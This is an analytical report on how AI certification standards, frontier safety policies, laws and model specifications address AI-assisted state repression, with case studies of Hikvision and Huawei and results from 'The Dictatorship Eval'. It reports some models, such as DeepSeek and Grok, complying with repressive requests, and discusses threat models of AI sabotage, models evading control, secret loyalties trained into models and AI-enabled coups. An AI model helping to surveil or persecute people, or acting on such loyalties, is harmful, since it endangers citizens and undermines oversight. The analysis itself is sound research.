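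A separate guide, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), goes into more detail. It covers people whom an AI system "and its foreseeable applications" can affect, and includes a list of harms and benefits and a sample form. It has separate headings for intended uses, unintended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and groups misuse with system failures.

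That arrangement works well if a city buys cameras to count cars and an officer points them at a mosque, because a supplier could foresee this misuse and design against it. But if the police write in the tender that the cameras are for mosques, the supplier has to list that as an intended use. The guide, ISO/IEC 42005, also has a heading on setting thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, where a company could naturally rule out ethnic profiling if it wanted to. Because the document is guidance, an auditor could not fail a company for ignoring it.

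### Controls on use and on customers

After assessing its risks, the company chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk, and compares them with a reference list of 38 in Annex A. It then writes a statement of applicability, giving its reasons for including or leaving out each control. It may leave out a control because its risk assessment did not find it necessary, so a company with loose criteria for acceptable risk may also end up with fewer controls.

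Control A.9.4 requires an organisation to ensure that an AI system "is used according to the intended uses" and the accompanying documentation. This rule works well against an officer who uses a surveillance system to look up a former partner. But if the documented use is to monitor a minority, the same rule requires the organisation to keep its officers to that use.

Control A.10.4 requires the company to consider the expectations and needs of its customers, which in the example means the police force. None of the 38 controls requires a supplier to find out why a customer wants a system, or to turn any customer away. Swaminathan and Danks proposed a checklist for Clearview AI that is stricter than anything in Annex A, beginning with whether the client's purpose is ethical and legal.

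Some of the controls could help the people under surveillance. The company must give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts (A.8.3), and the system must keep event logs at least while it is in use (A.6.2.8). Few people in detention will report impacts to a camera company. A.3.3 is more likely to matter because it gives staff a way to report concerns about the company's own role, and the guidance recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals. An engineer could use it to object to the mosque contract, but the managers who receive the objection may have signed that contract themselves.

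### Hikvision and Xinjiang

Hikvision, based in Hangzhou, is one of the world's largest makers of security cameras. In October 2025 the journalist Mark Rowe attended a British roadshow where the company was promoting ISO/IEC 42001 to the firms that install its products. Rowe (2025), in *Setting standard on 42001*, reports that the UK commercial director, Gary Harmer, had asked headquarters about the standard and learned that headquarters was already certified "for their own operations". Rowe doesn't give the certifier, the date or any further detail of the scope. Professional Security Magazine, which published the interview, has elsewhere listed some of Hikvision's certificates, including those for information security, privacy and software development, but not ISO/IEC 42001. Hikvision does not seem to have published the certificate, so the claim rests on Harmer's account.

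The public record is much more detailed on Hikvision's work in Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where researchers estimate the authorities have detained a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. Police there use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines information from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits, and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the mobile app that officers use to access the platform. Its report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), found that the app directed officers' attention to 36 types of people, including people who seldom socialise with their neighbours or often avoid using the front door.

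Human Rights Watch traced the app to a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company that also controls Hikvision's largest shareholder. This link does not prove that Hikvision helped build the platform. Reports on Hikvision's own contracts and products are stronger evidence, many of which come from IPVM, a US trade publication on video surveillance. In 2018 IPVM reported that Hikvision had won a project in one Xinjiang county that included face recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques. In 2019 it found a Hikvision web page in China advertising a camera that could supposedly tell Uyghurs from Han Chinese. Hikvision removed the page after IPVM asked about it. In 2022 IPVM reported that leaked police files described Hikvision cameras as connected to the IJOP. By then the US government had put Hikvision on its Entity List, which restricts exports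 to the companies it names.

Hikvision says that it respects human rights. It hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, to review five police projects in Xinjiang, and published one of his conclusions but not the full review. Prosper did not find that Hikvision had taken on the projects intending to abuse human rights, or that it had knowingly committed abuses or wilfully disregarded them. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2024 that Hikvision was ending the contracts. The Chinese government describes its policies in Xinjiang as measures against terrorism and extremism.

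Prosper's conclusion is about what Hikvision, the developer, wanted and knew. It could be correct even if the police, as the deployer, bought the cameras to decide whom to detain. An impact assessment under clause 6.1.4 covers what could happen to people, whatever the supplier wants. It would be hard to read a specification for cameras at 967 mosques without foreseeing that police would use them on people who go there.

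ISO and IEC published the standard years after Hikvision won these contracts, so no such assessment was due then. If the *Financial Times* report is right, Hikvision was already leaving the projects before Harmer spoke to Rowe, and the certificate may never have covered them. The phrase "for their own operations" also leaves it unclear whether the auditors looked at sales to police.

### Huawei

Huawei's certificate is much better documented. SGS (2026), a Swiss testing and certification company, announced it in March at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. It covers Huawei's businesses in communications infrastructure, consumer devices, cloud services, digital energy and intelligent vehicles. SGS assessed how Huawei governs AI through data management, model development, deployment and monitoring, and concluded that the company had embedded "responsible AI principles" throughout its governance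 framework. Huawei's representative said the company had always wanted its AI business to improve the well-being of people, society and the environment.

This scope is broad, and Huawei could easily have chosen a narrower one. But SGS defines it by line of business and doesn't mention in its announcement who the customers are or what they do with the products. In 2020 IPVM and the *Washington Post* reported on an internal Huawei document from 2018. It described a test, on Huawei's equipment, of another Chinese company's face recognition software, which could alert police when it recognised a Uyghur. Huawei said this was only a test and that nobody had used the system in practice. If a customer ordered such a system today, the cloud and infrastructure businesses that might supply it would fall within the certificate's scope. SGS doesn't say in the announcement whether Huawei's certified procedures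 would lead the company to refuse the order.

### Could an honest auditor have refused?

An auditor who wanted to refuse certification to a surveillance company would need to find a requirement the company had failed to meet. The table shows where the auditor could look. The third column is an estimate, because certifiers keep their audit files confidential.

| Subject | What the standard requires | What the auditor would probably see | What would count as a failure |
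|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Consider what each system is for | A product description that mentions public security | No record of the purpose |
| People affected | Assess intended use and foreseeable misuse | A completed impact assessment | No assessment, or one that omits the people under surveillance |
| Acceptable risk | Set criteria and compare risks with them | The criteria and a manager's approval | An untreated risk above the company's own limit |
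| Customers | Consider their expectations and needs | Tender documents and customer feedback | No sign that anyone considered them |
| Complaints | Give interested parties a way to report harm | A web form and a log | A form that does not work |

The client pays the certifier to check for the failures in the last column. That work does not include visiting a police station in Xinjiang, where the auditors would probably not be allowed in.

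Suppose the company writes in its impact assessment for the mosque project only that the cameras will improve public safety. An honest auditor should object, because the clause requires the company to consider the consequences for individuals and groups. The company could then add a paragraph acknowledging that police may detain worshippers, have a manager accept the risk, and resubmit the assessment. The assessment would be more accurate, but the cameras would still be at the mosques. Under ISO/IEC's general rules, a certifier with sufficient evidence of conformity grants the certificate.

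The standard uses the word "responsible" throughout but does not include it among its 26 definitions, and control A.9.3 leaves each organisation to write its own objectives for responsible use. An auditor who failed a client on the ground that helping to detain worshippers is not responsible use of AI would therefore be applying a personal view of ethics. That view might well be right, but the client could appeal and would have a good case.

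An auditor can more easily fail a company with high public principles than one with none. A company's AI objectives must be consistent with its AI policy, so if the policy promises to respect human rights, an objective to deliver ethnic alerts to the police contradicts it. The candid ministry would be especially hard to fail, since its policy, objectives and conduct all match.

An auditor may also have to refuse a client because of secrecy. Certifiers of AI management systems have had their own rules since July 2025, in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025). Before an audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any records because they are confidential. If the certifier concludes that it can't do an adequate audit without them, the audit cannot go ahead. A client might well withhold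 its police contracts in Xinjiang. But the certifier decides what is adequate, and it could reasonably conclude that it can judge a management system without reading individual contracts.

The same rules require each auditor to have at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, one year of work related to AI and 24 hours of audit training. The team must also understand impact assessment, bias and the legal obligations that apply to AI, but human rights are not listed separately. Someone who meets these requirements may be very good at spotting an incomplete log and still not recognise that a contract for a "safe county" is a plan to monitor Uyghurs.

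A certifier can also decline the work. In September 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that five auditing organisations, including Bureau Veritas of France and TÜV SÜD of Germany, would no longer inspect factories in Xinjiang for forced labour. They refused because auditors could not work freely there and workers could not safely tell them the truth. An auditor of Hikvision's headquarters in Hangzhou would have a different problem, because the office might be open, well organised and full of accurate records.

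A refusal by one certifier might also achieve little, because the company could apply to another. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* quotes BSI, the British standards company, describing the market for AI certification as increasingly crowded. ISO/IEC's general rules list the client's payment as a potential threat to a certifier's impartiality, along with auditors becoming too familiar with a client. SGS mentions years of "close collaboration" with Huawei on cybersecurity, privacy and vehicle safety. This is normal in the industry and does not suggest that SGS did anything wrong, but a certifier with such a relationship has a lot to lose by refusing.

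### The charge that certificates lend legitimacy

Critics of certification could say that it helps companies like these look ethical to buyers who will never read the standard. Industry statements about ISO/IEC 42001 support this criticism. Mike Gillespie, a consultant who ran workshops on the standard for Hikvision's sales team and installers, told Rowe that organisations can use certification to "prove that they do AI right". According to Professional Security Magazine, the camera maker Hanwha Vision calls its certificate a formal promise that a "human-centric" philosophy governs its entire AI process. In the related field of compliance management, Hikvision (2025) announced that SGS had certified its system, and said this affirmed that its compliance framework was in line with global standards.

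Certifiers can correctly reply that a certificate attests only to a process. ISO/IEC's rules for AI auditors require every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so a buyer who reads it will know that nobody has approved the cameras. But ISO/IEC's general rules also describe the value of certification as the degree of public trust that an impartial assessment establishes, and SGS's representative said that Huawei's new management system would support greater trust in AI across international markets. A certifier that advertises trust this broadly is partly responsible when buyers read too much into the certificate. It could at least state on each certificate that the auditors did not examine how customers use the products.

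A better reply is that certification creates records. A certified company must have an impact assessment, while a company with no management system may have no record of whom its cameras could hurt. Buyers and courts could demand to see the assessment, as they could the documents that NIST's MAP function calls for. The assessment would be particularly useful against the kind of defence Hikvision drew from Prosper's review, because a supplier that had written down what the police might do could not easily say later that it did not know.

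The company writes the impact assessment itself, so a cautious lawyer would advise keeping it vague, and the auditor might accept that. The police in Xinjiang are unlikely to ask for it, and the people under surveillance there have no practical way to obtain it.

Certifiers can also suspend or withdraw a certificate. They revisit clients regularly, and the general rules provide for complaints and special audits. A rights group could send SGS evidence that a certified business was supplying ethnic recognition software. SGS would have to decide whether the sale broke any requirement, and would face the same difficulties as the auditor who wanted to refuse certification. The group's best argument would probably be that the company had lied in its impact assessment or broken its own policy.

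If the complaint succeeded, the company might lose some sales to European customers who insist on the certificate. That risk could make a company that sells in both Manchester and Xinjiang hesitate to take a police contract. But police who had already bought the cameras could keep using them.

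## Frontier safety policies and the harms they choose to track

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses its own limits and can keep them private, but the leading AI companies have published some of theirs in frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a company commits to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards when a model reaches a set level. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had them by June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

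Each policy covers only a few harms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all track biological weapons, but none tracks state repression. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says companies' frameworks put less emphasis on some other risks, including unlawful surveillance.

### From threshold to safeguard

A company begins with a harm, such as an epidemic that someone starts on purpose. It works out who might try this and where they would get stuck. Then it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could get such a person past the obstacle. Before releasing a model, the company runs evaluations, which for biology might include questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. If the model reaches the threshold, the company needs safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security against theft of the model.

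OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each harm it tracks, High and Critical. In September 2026 the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model.

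OpenAI had to work out some of those safeguards late. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 version did not yet specify how the company would respond to a Critical model. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

A police force could use Astra to compile files on dissidents without coming close to this threshold. The evaluations measure whether a model can break into well-defended computers, which the police do not need to do because they own the computers that hold their files.

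Anthropic also judges its own models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what to release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

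In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A camera company could make the same argument for selling to the police in Xinjiang, since a rival would probably take the contract. The argument is stronger for Anthropic, because a careful developer that falls behind also loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. But in both cases the supplier's conduct comes to depend on its least scrupulous competitor.

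### Who the attacker is

Anthropic's policy is version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's is version 2, from April 2025, which it was rewriting in August. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The table gives the attacker that each company assumes for each harm, sometimes inferred from the wording of a threshold.

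| Company | Tracked harm | Assumed attacker | Is a state customer or company leader named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical training | No |
| Anthropic | New chemical and biological weapons | A well-funded team with expert staff | No, though a state programme would fit |
| Anthropic | Sabotage by AI systems | The model | No |
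| Anthropic | Automated research | Users, thieves, insiders and the model | Yes, users backed by top-tier states and the company's own CEO |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons | Novices and, at the Critical level, experts | No |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks | Hackers, or the model | No |
| OpenAI | AI that improves AI | Thieves, or the model | No |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | People with low to medium resources | No |
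| Google DeepMind | Cyberattacks | Hackers | No |
| Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation | Anyone who uses the model to change people's beliefs on a large scale | No, though a government would fit |
| Google DeepMind | Automated AI research and loss of control | Thieves, or the model | No |

A paying customer can count as an attacker in any of these rows, but only if it does something on the list. A police force that pays for access and builds no weapons is treated as an ordinary customer.

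Frontier safety policies mostly describe states as outsiders trying to get past a developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of its safety goals, describes staying ahead of "state-sponsored threat actors with large teams devoted to bypassing our safeguards". A government with a contract does not need such a team. Anthropic sells Claude Gov, a version of its Claude model, to US national security agencies, and its February 2026 *Risk Report* covers Claude Gov under the threat of sabotage by AI systems. The concern there is that the model might misbehave inside a government, and one pathway in the report is "decision sabotage within major governments", where the government would be the victim.

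Automated research is the exception in the table. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic recommends that a developer that reaches this threshold show that not even malicious insiders, including "the company's CEO", could use its models to cause a catastrophe. None of the three companies treats its own leader as a possible attacker anywhere else. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic can't promise to follow alone. In its own plans, Anthropic does promise to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. But the chief executive, who might be caught this way, also has the final say on the risk assessment.

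Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has pointed out that the bioweapon threat looks different when the actor is a state. A novice lacks knowledge, so a model that supplies it makes a large difference, and a filter that withholds it is a good safeguard. A state can hire biologists, and it has laboratories, secrecy and the authority to call its work defensive. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme behind a civilian agency, Biopreparat, after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

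Anthropic grants vetted users exemptions from its biology filters. This is sensible because vaccine researchers need answers that the filters would block, but a state laboratory with a public health mission is the kind of applicant that would pass the vetting. In 2025 Anthropic had a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". The current version refers to a well-resourced team instead, which could still include a state team. Anthropic would have to recognise such a team during vetting.

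### How companies choose the harms

The Frontier Model Forum lists four features of the risks that suit frontier safety policies. The model must add risk beyond what a search engine already creates, which the Forum calls marginal risk. The harm must be severe and large, for example tens of billions of dollars in damage. There must be a credible path to that harm. The harm must also be fast or irreversible, so that a company cannot wait for the first case before responding.

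The Forum adds that governments in different countries generally acknowledge these risks, whereas culture may affect how people see other risks. This is an advantage for a company that sells in many countries. But governments agree most easily about harms that someone else commits. Nearly all of them oppose terrorists using smallpox, for example, while they disagree about what the police may do to a crowd, and some of the governments that would have to agree are giving those police their orders.

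In its February risk report, Anthropic uses similar criteria. It looks for high expected damage (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) and a clear contribution by AI beyond other technologies. It also checks threats against history and gives extra weight to those with little early warning. The company says it can develop robust safeguards better by concentrating on a few risks than by covering many. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, thinks the resulting list is too short even for familiar threats. In a review of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, he calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threat models.

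OpenAI's criteria are the most explicit. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability counts only if it meets all five: it must be plausible as a source of harm, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria exclude even nuclear and radiological threats, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts in a lower tier for further research. The same announcement moved persuasion out of the framework, to be handled through rules for the models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI does not track repression either.

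### State repression under OpenAI's five criteria

A government could give a general-purpose model its intercepted messages, camera matches and travel records. The model could then write a file on each person likely to oppose the government and recommend whom to arrest.

Repression meets OpenAI's **plausible** criterion, which requires an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm. The path is short. The model finds critics, and the police arrest them. Police in Moscow and Xinjiang have already carried out the second step with much simpler software. There is also evidence that people try the first step with frontier models. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) describes people misusing Claude for spying, among misuse cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

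**Measurable.** OpenAI must be able to build tests that closely track the potential for harm. It could give police analysts a set of invented messages and count how many files they complete correctly in a day, with and without the model. This would cost less and be safer than a test involving viruses. But a model that is good at sorting customer complaints would also score well, and much of the danger depends on whether the user can wiretap and imprison people. Biology has a milder version of this problem, since the skills that help a poisoner also help a pharmacist, and OpenAI still tracks biological risk. Whether repression meets this criterion is debatable, but it probably does.

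OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Fining 9,500 marchers falls far short of this. Mass imprisonment by a police state that seldom hurts anyone might not qualify either, because the definition doesn't mention liberty. If a government locks up a million people for five years and each loses $10,000 a year in earnings, the loss is $50 billion, which is below the threshold. The imprisonment would then qualify only if thousands of prisoners died or were gravely injured, as happens in the worst cases of repression.

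OpenAI's **net new** criterion requires an outcome that was impossible with the tools of about 2021 at the same scale, for the same actor or at the same cost. East Germany's Stasi carried out mass surveillance without AI, but it had about 90,000 full-time employees for a population of around 16 million. If an officer needs half an hour a month to read one person's messages, reading those of ten million adults takes five million hours, or more than 31,000 officers working 160 hours each. Whether doing this with AI counts as net new depends on the government. A poor government that could do it with a few hundred staff and a cloud account would gain a new capability, while China, which already employs the officers, would gain less.

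One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a harm is that it be instantaneous or irremediable. Repression usually builds up over years, and people can undo some of it, as Hungary's parliament did after Orbán's defeat, which counts against tracking it. But the criterion also covers harms that become inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Repression therefore meets it only if it succeeds well enough to prevent a remedy. For example, a government that finds every organiser before the first meeting may never lose an election.

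OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets all five criteria, so capabilities that enable ordinary repression don't qualify, mainly because of how OpenAI defines severity. There is a decent case for tracking those that enable extreme repression. Without changing its criteria, OpenAI could add a category for models that let a small staff watch an entire population. It already tracks AI that improves AI, even though the path from there to thousands of deaths is longer and more speculative.

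### The case for a short list

The companies have good reasons to resist such a category. The best is that capability thresholds suit abilities that are still rare. If no model can design a new virus, it is useful to know when the first one can. But models can already read and summarise messages, and a government can run an open-weight model on its own computers. If every model has passed a test for years, the result doesn't help a company decide when to act.

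Considering marginal risk leads to the same conclusion. Suppose police already use System B to name 9,500 of 10,000 marchers, and a frontier model that reads the marchers' posts would raise this to 9,600. Withholding the model would spare 100 people from being named. That is worth doing if it has little downside, but it's a weak reason to delay a model that many hospitals and schools would use. The Forum itself warns that this kind of reasoning can lead to "risk creep". If every developer compares its model with those already on sale, each step can look small while the total risk keeps rising, and a government that has automated its files may go on to automate its interviews.

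The companies also say that they deal with other harms elsewhere. Anthropic points to its research on effects on society and to its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do. A usage policy addresses repression better than a capability threshold does, because it can forbid a purpose. The same model can summarise complaints for a bank or informers' reports for a secret police force, and only a rule about purposes can allow one use and forbid the other. A company can also train its models to refuse repressive uses, though testing is needed to find out how often they do.

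But moving a harm to the usage policy also removes most of the outside scrutiny. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, shows the full text to at least 200 employees, and in some circumstances must submit it to outside reviewers. It also protects staff who report breaches of that policy, and they can report anonymously. An employee troubled by a police contract would have to raise it some other way. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the scaling policy, but a contract to sort protesters would be consistent with it. Usage policies are also hard to enforce against a state that doesn't accept them, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon.

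The companies could keep their short lists of capabilities and still apply the same procedures to some of their customers. Without running a capability evaluation, a company could disclose in its risk report how many police and intelligence agencies use its models, what each is allowed to do with them, and what the company can see of that use.

### When leaders are the threat

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. The potential perpetrators it considers are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

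Seizing a country used to require the cooperation of many people. Soldiers had to occupy the television station and clerks had to keep the ministries open, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey one person. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, and that loyalty would pass to every system built on the model, including military ones. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade far better than their opponents.

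The proposed safeguards differ from those in most company policies because they apply to a model's owner as well as its users. Developers would adopt rules against helping with coups, train models to follow them, and enforce them even against senior staff. Independent auditors would check models for secret loyalties. Companies would share their strongest capabilities with several parties instead of one, and tell outsiders what their models can do and how the company is using them. Governments would set rules for their own use of AI, give legislatures more oversight of it, and buy from more than one supplier.

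Anthropic has adopted a few measures of this kind. It plans to keep logs that would help detect training data that conflicts with the published principles for its models. An insider might use such data to plant a loyalty in a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. But in May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its main security standard had to withstand. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the threats covered by the standard did not depend much on theft. This may be right if the threat is a novice with a virus, but it is much less reassuring if the threat is an executive who wants to take over a country.

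The argument about refusals in a coup also applies to most repression, where the government already holds power. A police force that wants to punish 9,500 people for marching needs officers to review footage, clerks to write the fines and drivers to make the arrests. Some of them will have relatives in the crowd. They can work slowly, lose a file or warn someone, so replacing any of them with a model removes a small safeguard.

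The remedies apply less well to long-established autocracies, because they rely on someone else having power, such as a legislature that asks questions or a board that can dismiss a chief executive. Such checks exist in the United States and Hungary, but a long-established autocracy has usually removed them. Its ruler also writes the law, so a rule that its AI systems must obey the law would be no obstacle.

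### A secure model and an unsafe system

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026), a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues more generally that these policies provide security under the name of safety. Security means enforcing a policy that the owner of a system has written. The international standard that Singhal cites defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. Society's values determine what is tolerable, and engineers must assess the whole system, including the people in it.

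Under a frontier safety policy, the developer writes the thresholds, decides which safeguards are sufficient, and checks whether the model stays within them. The policy mostly doesn't cover the people who deploy the model. Singhal notes that OpenAI's interest in models that copy themselves extends to models acting "when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative", a description that leaves out the person who gave the instruction. Singhal compares this with a gun locked in a safe that only its owner can open. The lock secures the gun and protects its owner, even when that owner is the police force, but people are safe only if laws and norms govern whoever holds the gun.

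Singhal overstates the case a little. Anthropic's risk reports must cover the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, which is more than checking that a model stays inside a boundary. Filters that stop a novice from making a pathogen also protect people with no connection to Anthropic. Singhal accepts that such measures can reduce real risks, but objects to treating them as proof that the risk is acceptable. This narrower objection seems right, because these companies, like users of NIST's framework, set their own risk tolerance.

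Singhal focuses mainly on the many people whose judgment goes into a model, from those who wrote its training data to those who set its thresholds. That is less useful when a customer intends harm, because the police chief is clearly responsible for the arrests and nobody needs to trace them back to a data labeller. Singhal's principle that responsibility should follow knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene does work here, and it assigns responsibility first to the chief and then to any supplier who knew. The standard of society's values is harder to apply, because a government that punishes its critics also strongly influences what society appears to tolerate.

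### Laws that make the policies binding

California and the European Union have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. The EU also added some harms that the companies had left out, while California mostly did not.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 and passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

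- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The fines for marchers fall outside all three items. They are also far too small, since 9,500 people would each have to pay more than $105,000 to reach $1 billion, even if a court counted a fine as property damage. If a drone killed 60 demonstrators on its own, that could qualify under the second item. It would not qualify if an officer had properly reviewed and approved each shot, because the model would then have had meaningful oversight. This distinction is reasonable in a law about machines out of control, but it makes the Act less applicable the more firmly a repressive government controls its system.

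The Act excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk. This probably makes little difference to domestic repression, most of which the definition already leaves out. It matters more for military and intelligence work. If a federal agency lawfully launches a cyberattack carried out by an AI system, the developer need not treat the attack as a catastrophic risk under the Act, even if it kills hundreds of people abroad. The exclusion covers only lawful operations, but the developer is unlikely to know enough about a classified operation to judge whether it is lawful. The exclusion does not mention foreign governments or state and local police.

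California's definition of catastrophic risk may spread. Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with California's in a legislative proposal published in June 2026. A legislature that copied California's definition in full would also copy its exclusion.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is formally voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show compliance with binding duties in the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Surveillance and repression are not among them, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The code mentions privacy, democratic processes and the concentration of power as things to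 consider. A company that took this instruction seriously would at least have to discuss what a government could do with its models.

The company would still make the first judgment, and it could conclude that the danger comes from the government rather than from the special abilities of its model. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much repression would not qualify, for the same reason that it rates low on marginal risk.

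The example of manipulation suggests that a regulator can still add to the harms a company tracks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Three months later the European code named harmful manipulation as a risk to assess, and OpenAI signed the code. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the code and California's Act. The code could also have named mass surveillance, and a revised version still could.

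## Tests of whether models refuse requests that serve repression

A list of tracked harms helps the marchers only if an AI company adds repression to it, and an impact assessment only if a manager acts on it. A model that refuses repressive requests can help them without the deployer's cooperation. If the police chief pastes in the marchers' posts and asks whom to arrest first, the model can decline, even though the chief is a paying customer with full authority over the system. The developer trained the model to refuse before the chief bought access, so the chief can't remove that behavior by changing the force's risk tolerance.

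### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which it published in January 2026. In a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* article, Anthropic writes that Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies even if the request comes from Anthropic. As written, the instruction covers an executive who misuses the company's own models, a threat that Anthropic's frontier safety policy mostly leaves out.

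OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. In this version, from October 2025, OpenAI commits to several red lines. Its models should never facilitate "persecution or mass surveillance", and it will not allow anyone to use them to erode participation in civic processes. These commitments cover every deployment, including sales to governments. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention the red lines.

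Anthropic wants Claude to recognise an illegitimate use of power and refuse to take part. OpenAI, by contrast, put its red lines in an overview written mainly for human readers, and tells its models to follow a chain of command in which fixed rules come first, followed by other instructions from OpenAI, then the business customer's, then the user's. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

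OpenAI says the rules that no customer can override are mostly about catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the chain of command. A fine for attending a banned march fits none of these well, because the government has made the fine lawful and nobody is physically hurt. The model could still refuse, since OpenAI wants the document's overview to settle cases where the detailed rules are ambiguous. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes, so they need to be tested.

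### The Dictatorship Eval

In March 2026, Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford University, tested whether AI models refuse requests that serve repression and published the results as *The Dictatorship Eval*. Hall wrote 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian governments and gave them all to five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. In some scenarios a government wants to watch or punish its citizens. In others a company wants to search user data for its critics, or to hide safety problems from inspectors.

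The test has six levels of difficulty. At Level 1, Hall asked directly for what the authoritarian wanted. Higher levels included euphemisms, documents and longer conversations. At Level 6, Hall asked for an ordinary coding task, such as fixing a bug, in software that plainly served an authoritarian purpose.

Other language models then scored each answer out of 5, in rotation so that none scored its own answers. Hall counted a score of 4 or 5 as resistance, meaning the model refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part. Hall planned to check a sample of the scores against human raters but had not done so when the results came out.

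Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted every Level 1 request, and Gemini resisted most of them. For example, GPT-5.4 refused to build a face recognition system to identify protest organisers. Grok complied with about half of the Level 1 requests and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. In one answer, DeepSeek designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and punished them for joining unauthorised protests.

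In longer conversations, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted every request, while Grok's resistance fell sharply and DeepSeek complied every time. GPT-5.4 also resisted every request that came with documents, but Claude did somewhat worse on these.

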